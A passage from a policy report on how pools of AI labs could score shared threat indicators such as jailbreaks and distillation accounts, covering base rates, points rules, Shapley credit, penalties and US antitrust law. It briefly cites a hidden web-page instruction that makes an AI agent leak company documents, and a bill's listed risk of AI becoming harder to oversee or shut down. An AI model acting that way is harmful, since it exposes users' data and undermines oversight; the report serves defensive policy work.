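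However, the six Google services were very different. A spammer has little use for fake YouTube likes, but someone trying to copy AI models may want answers from several labs at once and may deliberately spread requests among them. The overlap between labs could therefore be higher than 14%, at least for distillation. The study also tested only addresses, and a payment card or a distinctive pattern of requests may last longer. Its figures don't set an upper limit, but they are a reason for each pool to measure its own overlap.

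On each Google service, the worst 1% of abusive addresses produced 48% to 82% of the abuse, which is a strong reason not to score contributions by the number of addresses. One well-chosen address could be worth more than a thousand others. An assessor should ask how much abuse a report helped recipients stop. Every address should also have an expiry date, perhaps only a day away.

### How a good pattern can flag mostly innocent users

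Suppose a lab has a million accounts and 200 of them are copying its model. Another lab shares a behaviour pattern of evenly spaced requests all night that always ask for full reasoning. The pattern catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users, such as companies that process documents overnight.

| | Copiers | Innocent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |
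| Flagged accounts | 180 | 9,998 | 10,178 |

Only 180 of the 10,178 flagged accounts, or 1.8%, belong to copiers. The rest belong to innocent users, who outnumber copiers so heavily that 1% of them is still a large group. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 85% of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent users. For copiers to make up half of the flagged accounts, the pattern could flag only about one innocent user in 5,550.

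The pattern can still be useful alongside a second sign. Suppose the lab then looks for a payment card that appears on several accounts, which is true of 80% of copiers and 1% of innocent users. If the two signs are independent, 144 copiers and about 100 innocent users have both, so 59% of the remaining accounts are copiers. More innocent users would remain if the signs go together, as they may when a company runs several accounts overnight on one card. A person should review the accounts before the lab bans anyone.

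The same pattern can look excellent in a different group of users. Suppose 10,000 accounts come through a reseller that copiers favour, and 2,000 of them are copiers. The pattern flags 1,800 copiers and 80 innocent users, so 96% of the accounts it flags are copiers. A submitter could truthfully report that figure, but a recipient who applied the pattern to all its users would get the 1.8% instead. The submitter should therefore report the share of abusers the pattern catches, the share of innocent users it flags, and which accounts it tested. A recipient can then estimate the result for its own users, although its innocent users may behave differently from those tested.

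### A grading sheet for three submissions

An assessor could put these tests on one sheet, with a grade for each measure but no total, because turning grades into points and thresholds is a separate decision.

| Measure | For a jailbreak | For accounts or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How often does it give real help over 20 or more tries, compared with plain asking? | How many matches does the recipient's own review confirm? |
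| Relevance | On which other labs' current models does it work? | Which other labs find matches? |
| Novelty | How much of it gets past defences built from earlier reports? | How many confirmed matches had the recipient missed? |
| Context | Does it state the failed safeguard, the severity, any known actor, and a fix with its costs? | Does it state the behaviour, the actor, the confidence for each account and an expiry date? |
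| Speed | Did it arrive before publication and before recipients had fixed the flaw? | Were the accounts still active? |

In this invented example, three of the six labs in a pool contribute indicators. Lab A sends 1,000 rewordings of a jailbreak that has been public for five months. Lab B sends 12 examples of a new family of jailbreaks, with a fix. Lab C sends a list of 50 suspect accounts, with the addresses and payment traces that link them.

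| Measure | Lab A: 1,000 rewordings | Lab B: new family and fix | Lab C: 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | **Good.** In a sample of 50, 45 usually work on Lab A's own model | **Good.** They work in 14 of 20 tries on average, and plain asking in none | **Fair.** Recipients find 14 matches and confirm 11 |
| Relevance | **Poor.** One of the five other labs is still vulnerable | **Good.** Three of the five are vulnerable | **Fair.** Two of the five find matches |
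| Novelty | **Poor.** A filter trained on 20 blocks 970 of the rest | **Good.** No existing filter stops them | **Good.** Recipients had missed seven of the 11 |
| Context | **Poor.** Lab A names only the model | **Good.** The fix blocks 95% and adds 0.2% more refusals of innocent requests | **Fair.** Lab C describes the behaviour but gives no confidence or expiry date |
| Speed | **Poor.** Attackers have had it for five months | **Fair.** Lab B waited 19 days for its own fix, but nothing was public | **Good.** The list arrived the day after detection |

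Lab A would rank first by volume and Lab B last. Lab A helped one lab that had missed a well-known jailbreak, but it could have done so with a single example. Lab B's contribution is clearly the best of the three, even though its delay left three other labs exposed for 19 days. Lab B would have received a better grade for speed if it had sent an alert on the first day and the fix later.

Lab C is the hardest to grade. Three of its 14 matches were innocent people who shared an office address with an abuser, so a recipient that banned all 14 without a review would have punished those three. The other 36 accounts matched nothing in any other lab's records, but they may belong to people who abuse only Lab C's model or who use different cards and addresses elsewhere. The assessor should not grade those 36 for correctness unless Lab C can show evidence from its own investigation.

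## Turning quality measures into scores and membership rules

A lab can see from a grading sheet where its contribution was weak, but to set a minimum requirement, a pool has to turn the grades into points. The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), whose members are competing security companies, has done this since 2017, so it is the closest working precedent for AI labs.

### The CTA's points rule

Michael Daniel, the CTA's first president, explained the rule in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). An algorithm scored each member's submissions. An "observable", the CTA's word for an item such as an internet address or a malicious file, earned 5 points if it was new to the CTA. Each piece of context, such as the group behind the attack or the industry targeted, earned 10. Every member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day.

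A member could meet this 10,000-point minimum with 2,000 bare items at 5 points each, or with 400 items that each had two pieces of context and so earned 25 points (5 + 2 × 10). The rule therefore gave members a good reason to add context, which a simple count doesn't. But a member could still meet the minimum without adding any, and Daniel mentioned no points for accuracy, relevance or speed. He expected the CTA to refine the algorithm as it learned which items and kinds of context its members valued most.

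The 10,000-point figure may no longer apply. In a later interview with SC Media, when the CTA had 26 members, Daniel said its bylaws required each company to submit a certain amount of data a week, which the CTA then graded, but he gave no number. The interview marked the CTA's 100 millionth shared observable, so the alliance was still celebrating volume even though it scores context.

Daniel also said that the CTA could in theory expel a freeloader but had never needed to, and that it had never rejected an applicant for failing its criteria. The minimum doesn't seem to have put companies off. The CTA had 16 members when Daniel testified to the US Senate (*Defending Against Cyber Threats*, 2018) and 32 when he testified to the House (*Homeland Cybersecurity*, 2021). The growth is weaker evidence that the minimum made anyone share more. Security companies find new malicious files all the time,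 so 10,000 points may have been easy to earn, and companies that expected to fall short may never have applied.

In *The Cyber Threat Alliance*, founding member Palo Alto Networks gave another reason for requiring everyone to contribute. It wrote that in many sharing agreements, larger companies supply most of the information and smaller ones take more than they give, which can cause resentment. A uniform minimum is a crude solution because it requires as much from a company that sees few attacks as from one that sees many. A pool of AI labs could instead base each lab's minimum on what that lab probably saw, using the log searches described earlier.

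The points rule would also have given no credit for one of the CTA's most useful exchanges. When the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017, security companies looked for the phishing emails they assumed were carrying it. The CTA's members compared notes and found that none of them had seen one, so WannaCry was probably spreading some other way. Daniel told SC Media that this probably cut the response time by 24 to 72 hours. A member's report that it had seen no emails would have earned no points because it contained no new observable.

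In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, Daniel (2025) draws lessons from the CTA's first four years. He says that only automated sharing can handle technical data at scale, but that analysts also need to talk to one another. He found building trust harder than building the technology. The CTA shares ten types of information, from indicators to best practices, and he advises companies to concentrate on the types they produce better than their peers. A single points total fits this advice poorly, because a company that specialises in fixes may look like a poor supplier of indicators. Points work better as a minimum for routine data, with a separate review for everything else.

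### The same rule in a jailbreak pool

Suppose a pool of AI labs adopted the 2017 rule. One lab submits 1,000 rewordings of one jailbreak, with no context. Another submits one new family of jailbreaks with eight pieces of context, including the safeguard that failed, the models affected and a fix. If every rewording counts as new, the first lab earns 5,000 points and the second earns 85 (5 + 8 × 10).

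Changing the weights does not solve this. For the new family to score higher, each piece of context would have to be worth more than 624 points, since (5,000 − 5) / 8 ≈ 624.4. The first lab could then write a script to attach context to every rewording. Even at 10 points per label, adding two standard labels to each rewording would raise the lab's score to 25,000.

What does work is to score each family once, however many versions a lab submits:

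| Submission | 2017 rule | 1 point per new item instead of 5 | One score per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bare rewordings | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 rewordings with the same two labels | 25,000 | 21,000 | 25 |
| One new family with eight pieces of context | 85 | 81 | 85 |

If the pool already had the jailbreak, the bare rewordings would earn nothing. The filter test from the previous section is a practical way to decide what counts as one family. If a filter trained on a few examples blocks the rest, they belong together. A few rewordings do help recipients test their filters, so the pool could give 5 points for the first version, 2.5 for the second, 1.25 for the third and so on. A lab's total for the family would then stay below 10 points, however many versions it sent.

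The 2017 rule, as Daniel described it, also has no penalty for being wrong, and an invented item is always new. Suppose a correct item earns 5 points and a wrong one loses *L*. A lab that thinks an item has a probability *p* of being correct can expect to earn

5*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *L* / (5 + *L*). With a penalty of 5 points, a lab gains by submitting anything it thinks is more likely right than wrong, but with a penalty of 20 it has to be more than 80% sure. A high penalty makes sense for internet addresses that recipients block automatically. For an alert marked as unconfirmed, the penalty should be small or zero, because recipients know to check it and a high penalty would delay the warning.

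A daily minimum would not suit jailbreaks either. A lab that reported twelve new jailbreak families in a year, each with eight pieces of context, would earn 1,020 points, or about a tenth of what a CTA member needed in one day. New families appear irregularly, so the pool should set its own minimum and apply it over a whole year.

### Scoring what each lab adds

Two labs may report the same family, so even with one score per family, the pool has to decide who gets the credit. One approach, called leave-one-out scoring, credits each lab with the value the pool would lose without its reports.

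Suppose Lab A knows jailbreak families 1 to 4, Lab B knows families 3 to 5 and Lab C knows only family 6. Family 6 is worth 10 to the pool because it works on every lab's best model. The other five are worth 1 each, so the whole pool is worth 15.

If Lab A left, the pool would lose families 1 and 2 but keep 3 and 4, which Lab B also knows, so Lab A scores 2. Lab B scores 1, because the pool would lose only family 5 without it, and Lab C scores 10. The scores add up to 13, which is 2 less than the pool is worth, because no lab gets credit for families 3 and 4. The pool would keep those families if either Lab A or Lab B left.

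The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, shares out the missing credit. Each lab's score is the average amount it adds when the labs join the pool one at a time, taken over every possible order. Lab A adds 4 if it joins before Lab B and 2 if it joins after. Lab B adds 3 if it joins before Lab A and 1 if it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the six possible orders, so Lab A gets (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 and Lab B gets (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Lab C adds 10 in every order, so it gets 10.

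| | Families | Worth of its families | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1 to 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Lab B | 3 to 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lab C | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 17 | 13 | 15 |

When each family has a fixed worth, as here, the pool can calculate the Shapley value simply by dividing each family's worth equally among the labs that knew it.

The two methods can disagree much more than this. If six labs all independently found the same ten families, each worth 1, every lab would have a leave-one-out score of zero. All six would look like free-riders, although together they had supplied the whole pool. The Shapley value would give each lab about 1.67. Leave-one-out scoring is still useful for estimating how much the pool would lose if a particular lab left.

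Leave-one-out scores can also add up to more than the contributions are worth together. Suppose Lab A has account records from a distillation campaign and Lab B has the payment traces. Neither is useful alone, but together they expose the campaign, which is worth 10 to the pool. The pool would lose that 10 if either lab left, so each lab gets a leave-one-out score of 10, for a total of 20. The Shapley value gives each lab 5, which adds up to the correct total of 10.

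The Shapley value has its own weakness in that it can reward copying. If Lab A took family 6 from the pool and resubmitted it as its own discovery, Lab A's score would rise from 3 to 8 and Lab C's would fall from 10 to 5. Under leave-one-out scoring, Lab A would gain nothing, but Lab C's score would drop to zero. With either method, the pool should credit only labs that knew of a family before the pool circulated it. A lab still writing its report could prove this by filing a dated fingerprint of its notes, which wouldn't reveal their contents.

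Both methods depend on the assessor's judgement of what each family is worth, so a precise calculation can make the scores look more objective than they are. In this example, that judgement matters more than the choice of method. If the assessor had valued family 6 at 1 instead of 10, Lab C would have scored 1 and fallen behind Lab A on both methods.

### A quality gate that shut out new threats

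A pool might try to avoid such judgements by giving credit only to items that pass an automatic check. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which ran a check like this on contributions before they reached users. The coalition began in March 2020 as a chat group for security professionals who wanted to stop criminals from exploiting the pandemic, and over 4,000 people joined within about three months. Volunteers and companies submitted suspicious web domains, and the coalition published a list that anyone could use to block them.

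At first, volunteers checked the submissions by hand. The coalition then automated the work with VirusTotal, a scanning service. Domains flagged by at least ten scanners went on the list, those with four to nine detections needed a manual review, and those with fewer were dropped. VirusTotal had 84 scanners for domains, but only 23 of them detected more than 5% of the listed domains, so the threshold for automatic listing equalled nearly half the number of scanners that contributed much.

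This kept false alarms low. When the researchers visited 250 newly listed domains, they judged only three to be legitimate, although 71% were unavailable and so hard to judge. But only 5.14% of the domains that volunteers submitted through the coalition's main sharing platform reached the list, and most of the list came from commercial companies.

The coalition also drifted from its purpose. Before it reset the list in April and moved to automatic checks, up to 73% of the domains had pandemic-related words in their names. Afterwards the share was between 1.4% and 3.6%. Over the whole period, more of the listed domains contained "whatsapp" than contained any of the 370 pandemic-related keywords.

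The researchers then looked for what the list had missed. They found about three million domains with pandemic-related names, of which only 610 had ten or more detections. Another 5,767 fell into the range for manual review, and the researchers doubted that the few volunteers could keep up. Some of those domains were probably real threats that most scanners did not yet detect.

The 5.14% figure doesn't measure how many good submissions the coalition lost, because the study doesn't show how many of the rejected domains were malicious. The two most active volunteers drew on newly registered domains, many of which may have been harmless. The commercial feeds also contained a lot of ordinary phishing, which would have diluted the list under any check. Still, the list helped most with pandemic-related domains. Existing defences had already acted on 58.4% of all listed domains before they appeared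 on it, but on only 25.1% of the pandemic-related ones.

The list did protect people. Its founder, Joshua Saxe, wrote in Sophos AI's *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) that Quad9, a free service that blocks malicious domains, had used it to stop more than 10 million attempts to load malicious content. Bouwman and colleagues found that Quad9 blocked as few as 30% of the listed domains before adopting the list in May, and almost all of them afterwards.

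An AI pool that copied this check would do even worse with jailbreaks. If it gave credit only to prompts that several labs' filters flagged, it would reject any jailbreak that got past those filters, which is the kind the labs most need to know about. The pool could accept items that pass, and circulate uncertain ones with a warning and provisional credit until someone has tested them. It should also check a random sample of what it rejects, to estimate how many good items it is losing.

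The coalition's organisers noticed that good indicators from a company they trusted were failing because too few scanners recognised them, so they lowered the threshold for trusted companies. They also built a tool that let ordinary members help with the checking, but released it in June, when most members had stopped taking part. Only 47 of the 738 people accepted into the main sharing group submitted an indicator, and ten of them made 90% of the submissions. A small pool of labs has fewer items to check and could plan for manual review from the start.

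### What happens to a member with a low score

Existing sharing bodies rely more on judgement than on points when they deal with members. The rules below come from four bodies besides the CTA. The Euro Cyber Resilience Board's *Cyber Information & Intelligence Sharing Initiative* (2020) is a rulebook for European financial infrastructures and central banks. CI-ISAC's *Operating Rules* (2026) govern an Australian centre for critical infrastructure. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* apply to financial firms worldwide. Shadowserver (2026), a security non-profit, publishes a table of benefits for its partners.

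| Consequence | Nearest precedent | Risk in a pool of AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The European initiative starts with a private warning | A lab that withholds on purpose may ignore it |
| Lower tier | FS-ISAC considers sharing activity when it fills its threat committees | The highest scorers may take control of the scoring |
| Delayed access | CTA members see some reports before the public | The lab's users stay exposed to a known threat |
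| Higher fee | CTA fees vary with a company's revenue | A rich lab may prefer to pay |
| Expulsion | The European, Australian and CTA rules all allow it | The pool loses the lab's future reports |

The European initiative is the best model for a private notice. It expects every member to contribute, which it defines as sharing information and taking part in calls and meetings. If one member complains about another, the secretariat establishes the facts, then privately asks the second member to improve. If nothing changes, the whole community discusses the problem. Only then can members vote by simple majority to expel the member. An expelled member must delete all the data it received and gets no refund for that year. Organisations from outside the founding group also spend a year as prospective members while the others evaluate their participation. A trial year would suit a pool of AI labs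 admitting new developers, because it is easier to refuse full membership than to revoke it.

A private conversation also lets a lab explain a legal obstacle or a lack of staff, which an automatic penalty would punish as if it were deliberate withholding.

Lower tiers work best when they reduce a member's influence but not its protection. Shadowserver has five partner levels, which carry 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 votes on some of its priorities, such as which kinds of decoy systems to deploy. A pool could set each lab's level by its contributions and let labs vote on, for example, which jailbreaks to research next. But if there were one lab at each level, the top lab would hold 10 of the 21 votes and need only one ally for a majority. These votes should never cover the scoring weights, because the leading labs could then choose weights that kept them in the lead.

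Delayed access would be a severe penalty. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance often see reports 24 to 72 hours before the public, according to a post by the alliance (2025). If a pool withheld a working jailbreak from a low-scoring lab for three days, attackers could use it against that lab's customers, who had no say in what the lab contributed. A pool could reasonably delay research datasets and draft guidance instead, and send urgent warnings to everyone at once.

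A higher fee avoids this harm, but it has to be high enough to make contributing the better choice. In the earlier six-lab example, contributing cost a lab 3 units a year, so a lab would save 1 by paying a fee of 2 instead. Even a fee above 3 might fail if contributing also helped the lab's rivals. The pool could spend the fees on its own jailbreak research, so it would at least get something from labs that chose to pay.

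Expelling a lab deprives the others of anything it might have reported later, and as the earlier example showed, the threat of expulsion works only if enough other labs contribute. Whether rivals may lawfully expel one another is a separate question. Expulsion is easier to justify for dishonesty than for a low score. CI-ISAC requires members to take reasonable care that their information is accurate, to correct mistakes as soon as practicable, and not to deceive one another intentionally. Like these rules, a scoring scheme should treat honest mistakes differently from deception.

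CI-ISAC's procedure also lets an accused member defend itself. A complaint goes to a mediator, and the accused can appeal to an independent arbitrator. If there are aggravating factors, the arbitrator can recommend expulsion, and the board decides. The arbitrator's reasons go to all members and set a precedent for later cases. The process is fair but slow. The deadlines for appointing the mediator, filing an appeal, answering it and appointing the arbitrator add up to about 12 weeks, not counting the time the mediator and arbitrator need to reach their decisions. The procedure would make sense for a lab accused of inventing indicators, but much less for one disputing a few points.

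None of these rulebooks contains evidence that its penalties made members contribute more. The CTA has never expelled anyone, so its record can't show whether expulsion would work. A new pool should therefore start with private notices and limits on influence, which do little damage if the score is wrong.

### How labs could game the score

Once points affect access or money, labs have a reason to earn them with as little work as possible, for example by splitting one discovery into many small ones. Scoring by family prevents the simplest version of this, but a lab could still claim that one family is ten. The assessor can remove the incentive by scoring the whole discovery first and then dividing that score among its parts. A discovery worth 10 points then earns 10 in total, however many parts the lab splits it into.

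Members can also inflate their counts by submitting things that anyone could find. FS-ISAC doesn't count publicly available information as a member submission unless the member can connect it to events at its own firm. Under CI-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guidelines*, members should not send open-source technical indicators, or other members' indicators without permission. A jailbreak pool could adopt FS-ISAC's rule almost unchanged. A lab would get no credit for copying a jailbreak from a public forum, but it would get some for reporting that a criminal group had used that jailbreak on its service.

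Labs could also pad their reports with vague context. If every completed field earns 10 points, a lab can write "unknown actor", "various targets" and "monitor the situation" and earn 30 points. The pool could instead give credit for context only when a recipient used it, for example to build a filter or identify a linked account. But recipients compete with the lab that sent the report and may not want to admit that it helped them. Asking them for records, such as the date they deployed a fix, is safer than asking for a rating out of ten.

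Hoarding is harder to detect, and a daily minimum like the CTA's can encourage it. A member that found 4,000 new addresses on Monday could send 2,000 that day and save the rest for Tuesday, meeting the minimum on both days. Daniel does not say whether the CTA let members count a surplus toward the next day's minimum, which would remove this incentive.

A lab might also delay reporting a threat until it becomes more serious. Suppose reporting a jailbreak earns 2 points while nobody is using it and 8 points four weeks later, when criminals have adopted it. If there is a 30% chance that another lab reports it first and takes all the credit, waiting earns 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points on average. The lab therefore scores higher by waiting while the danger grows than by reporting immediately.

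The pool can reverse this by reducing the credit for each day of delay:

credit = worth × (1/2)^(*d*/*h*)

Here *d* is the number of days between discovery and the first alert, and *h* is the number of days in which the credit halves. If *h* is 7, the 8 points shrink to 0.5 after four weeks, so the lab scores higher by reporting at once for 2 points. The lab in the previous section that waited 19 days for its own fix would keep 64% of its credit if *h* were 30 but only 15% if *h* were 7, so a short period is fair only if the pool accepts early alerts.

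This formula also gives labs a reason to lie about when they discovered something. *A Reputation-based Approach using Consortium Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2021) treats false reporting by members as a weakness of sharing platforms and proposes tracking members' reputations on a blockchain, a record that several parties keep jointly so that none of them can secretly change it. *Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technologies for Cyberthreat Intelligence Sharing* (2025) describes a similar proposal for rating shared information. Such a record can prove when a report reached the pool and that nobody altered it afterwards, but someone still has to repeat the test to confirm that a jailbreak works and check the claimed discovery date against the lab's own logs.

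## Antitrust, privacy and competitive limits on scoring labs

A pool that checks its members' logs and penalises low scorers requires rivals to exchange inside information and act together against a competitor. In the United States, either can break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which Schnabel and Crane describe as a fact-specific inquiry into how a restraint harms competition and whether competitive benefits justify that harm. Sharing a jailbreak and its fix would probably pass this test. A score is harder to defend because it describes a competitor and the pool may act on it.

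### Protection for cybersecurity sharing

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that some companies were similarly reluctant to share cybersecurity threat information because advisers had warned them about exchanges with competitors. The agencies said in a joint statement that they did not consider antitrust law "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

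The statement told companies how two federal agencies saw the matter. As Schnabel and Crane point out, such a statement can't stop a customer or a competitor from suing, or protect anyone from claims under state law. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law that also makes auditors count AIS indicators. Its main provisions for a sharing pool are these:

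- *Antitrust*: private companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators, or by helping one another against threats, for cybersecurity purposes.
- *Liability*: courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving indicators, provided that the company followed the Act's rules.
- *Limits*: the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

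Schnabel and Crane think the antitrust provision made the law far clearer but may not have changed much about what was lawful. The provision covers indicators and assistance but doesn't mention ratings of members. An ISAC that scored its members would have to argue that the scores help to prevent or investigate threats, which is plausible for a private feedback report but much less so for a public league table.

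As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December, under a stopgap extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*), once during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

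Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that business groups want Congress to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill. Renewal has been delayed because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

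A lapse in the Act would not make sharing illegal. Companies would rely on ordinary antitrust law and the 2014 statement, and the Act would still protect what they had shared while it was in force. But a pool that relies on the Act should decide in advance what its members will do if the Act expires. Otherwise each lab's lawyers will decide separately, and scores for the month of the lapse will mostly reflect how cautious those lawyers are.

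### Which misuse indicators the Act covers

The Act defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify, for example, a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or another attribute of a cybersecurity threat. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to unauthorised harm to an information system or the data in it, excluding any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

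The definition therefore depends on harm to computers and data, but some of the worst uses of AI harm people in other ways. The answers below are inferences from the Act's wording, and a court could disagree with the less certain ones.

| Misuse indicator | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An address behind an attempt to steal a model's files | Yes | Someone is trying to break into an information system |
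| A hidden instruction on a web page that makes an AI agent leak a company's documents | Yes | It defeats a security control and exposes data |
| Accounts that write emails to trick staff into revealing passwords | Yes | The passwords would let the attacker into a system |
| A jailbreak that produces working attack code | Probably | An attacker could use the code against other systems |
| Accounts that distil a model | Doubtful | They may only be breaking the terms of service |
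| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon | Probably not | The weapon threatens people and not a computer system |
| Accounts that write romance scams or fake political posts | Usually not | No system's security is at risk |

Distillation is the most contested case. A lab could argue that its model's hidden reasoning is confidential data and that fake accounts access it without authorisation. Someone suing the lab could reply that the account holders were paying customers who only broke the terms of service. The answer might depend on whether the account belonged to a consumer or a business, which a lab acting quickly may not know.

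Schnabel and Crane write that the Act doesn't cover current AI risks because it focuses on traditional cybersecurity. That claim is too broad for the first few rows of the table but fair for the biological jailbreak, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does cover. An assessor could mark each kind of indicator as protected, unprotected or doubtful, and score the protected kinds separately. Otherwise a lab with careful lawyers would lose points for withholding the items with the weakest legal protection.

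### How antitrust law affects sharing about distillation

Competitors who want to cooperate also have less general guidance than before. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* from 2000. The guidelines didn't mention AI, but they gave companies some idea of how the agencies would view a joint project. The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement, and several organisations, including the research institute RAND, responded by asking for guidance on AI security. The agencies had issued no such guidance when Schnabel and Crane wrote in mid-2026.

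A company can ask the FTC for an opinion on its own plans or request a business review from the Justice Department. Schnabel and Crane object that both often take months, which is too slow when a jailbreak is spreading. The objection is weaker for a scoring scheme, because a pool can write its rules long before it needs them, submit them for review, and give members only private feedback while it waits.

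Legal uncertainty can affect what members share, for example about distillation. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the forum's executive director asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Schnabel and Crane quote him as saying that members took "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it.

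Yet Bloomberg Law had reported two months earlier that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already exchanging information on the subject. The two accounts appear compatible, because Bloomberg Law described an exchange for detecting distillation, the part Meserole said members had cautiously discussed, but neither account describes what the labs exchanged. Bloomberg Law also wrote about three companies, whereas Meserole spoke for six.

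There is a legal reason to separate detection from response. A lab that receives a list of suspicious proxies can decide for itself whether to block them, but if several labs agree to block the same customers, their joint refusal to deal is much closer to a boycott. A scheme can therefore give points for signs of distillation, such as the account details, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends sharing. It should not give points for banning accounts that another member reports, because that would push the labs towards a common decision.

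A bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help counter foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Technical guidance from the institute could give labs common definitions for their indicators, but it would not settle the antitrust question.

### What the Schiff-Banks bill would protect

Another bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, deals with antitrust law directly. U.S. senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with House members from both parties. It would let two or more organisations outside the federal government exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks without violating antitrust law. Assistance includes data, software and staff, so a pool could lend an analyst to a lab that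 lacked people to write reports.

The bill covers the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- fall victim to theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or serve one of them as a weapon, in a way that poses a significant threat to national security
- give substantial help to someone who develops or uses a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
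- disrupt critical infrastructure with serious consequences
- become much harder for the people responsible to oversee or shut down
- improve AI capabilities autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

This list would protect a report of the biological jailbreak but not most reports of ordinary fraud, because a gang that uses a chatbot to write romance scams doesn't threaten national security or critical infrastructure. Influence operations are less clear. If the Russian government ran one, a lab could argue that Russia had "weaponized" or "deployed" AI in a way that threatened national security. The bill would not cover the same operation by an American marketing firm or, in most cases, distillation by an American start-up.

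A lab often doesn't know at first who controls a group of accounts. Because the bill refers to the *potential* for harm, a lab that honestly suspected a Chinese developer could probably share its evidence before it was sure. But this also gives labs a reason to blame one of the four countries. If the scheme awarded points for naming the actor, a lab that wrote "probably China" would gain both points and legal protection. The assessor should therefore give no credit for attribution without evidence.

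The organisations must also act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, although the bill allows an insubstantial element of other purposes. Sending a rival a jailbreak with a fix should easily qualify. A score is less certain to qualify, because the bill protects work on evaluating and reducing risks, while a score evaluates the labs. The pool could argue that feedback reduces risk by improving reports. That argument would be weaker if the leading lab advertised its rank to customers, or if the score determined how much each lab paid.

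Recipients would have to use the information for security and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. For example, a lab could let its security team read a rival's jailbreak report but would need to keep the report from the people who set prices or write sales pitches. The same separation should apply to scores. On a plain reading, a recipient without such controls would lose its own protection, but the sender would not.

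If someone sued, the lab would have to prove that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. The scoring scheme's records would be evidence. Rules that the members fixed before seeing any scores would help the lab, as would a dated reason for each deduction. An email in which a manager looked forward to a rival's bad score would hurt its case.

The bill deals only with antitrust law. Unlike the 2015 Act, it does not protect against other kinds of lawsuit, so a user could still sue a lab for sharing private data. Its confidentiality clause covers only the notices that companies would send to the Justice Department before jointly delaying an AI system, so it would not keep a pool's scores from the public if the government obtained them.

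### Could a pool expel a low-scoring rival?

The bill would not protect expulsion, because expulsion is neither an exchange of information nor a form of assistance. The bill also states that its exemption for sharing does not permit boycotts. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes this as an explicit prohibition, but the text only leaves boycotts subject to existing antitrust law.

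Under that law, expelling a member can be an illegal boycott. In the most relevant Supreme Court case, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member. The Court held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something a business needs to compete. Otherwise, courts must examine the actual effect on competition.

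A pool of the largest AI developers is more exposed to antitrust claims than a group of stationers, because together its members probably do have market power. The pool could argue that a lab can build and sell models without belonging, as the developers outside the Frontier Model Forum do now. That defence would weaken if large customers began to require membership, or if attacks became so frequent that a lab couldn't run a safe service without the pool's warnings.

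A pool that wants to keep expulsion as a last resort should publish its criteria, give the accused lab a hearing and let it reapply. The cooperative in the 1985 case held no hearing, and the Court did not consider that decisive, but a hearing produces a record of the reasons for expulsion. That record would help show that the members weren't simply getting rid of a competitor.

Withholding urgent warnings from a low-scoring lab would be riskier still. Under the bill, even if the members proved their good faith, the Attorney General could seek an injunction by showing that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall. Delaying a warning about a working jailbreak by three days could well do that. The bill also still allows private lawsuits over anything it doesn't exempt, so the penalised lab could sue too.

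### The debate and the bill's prospects

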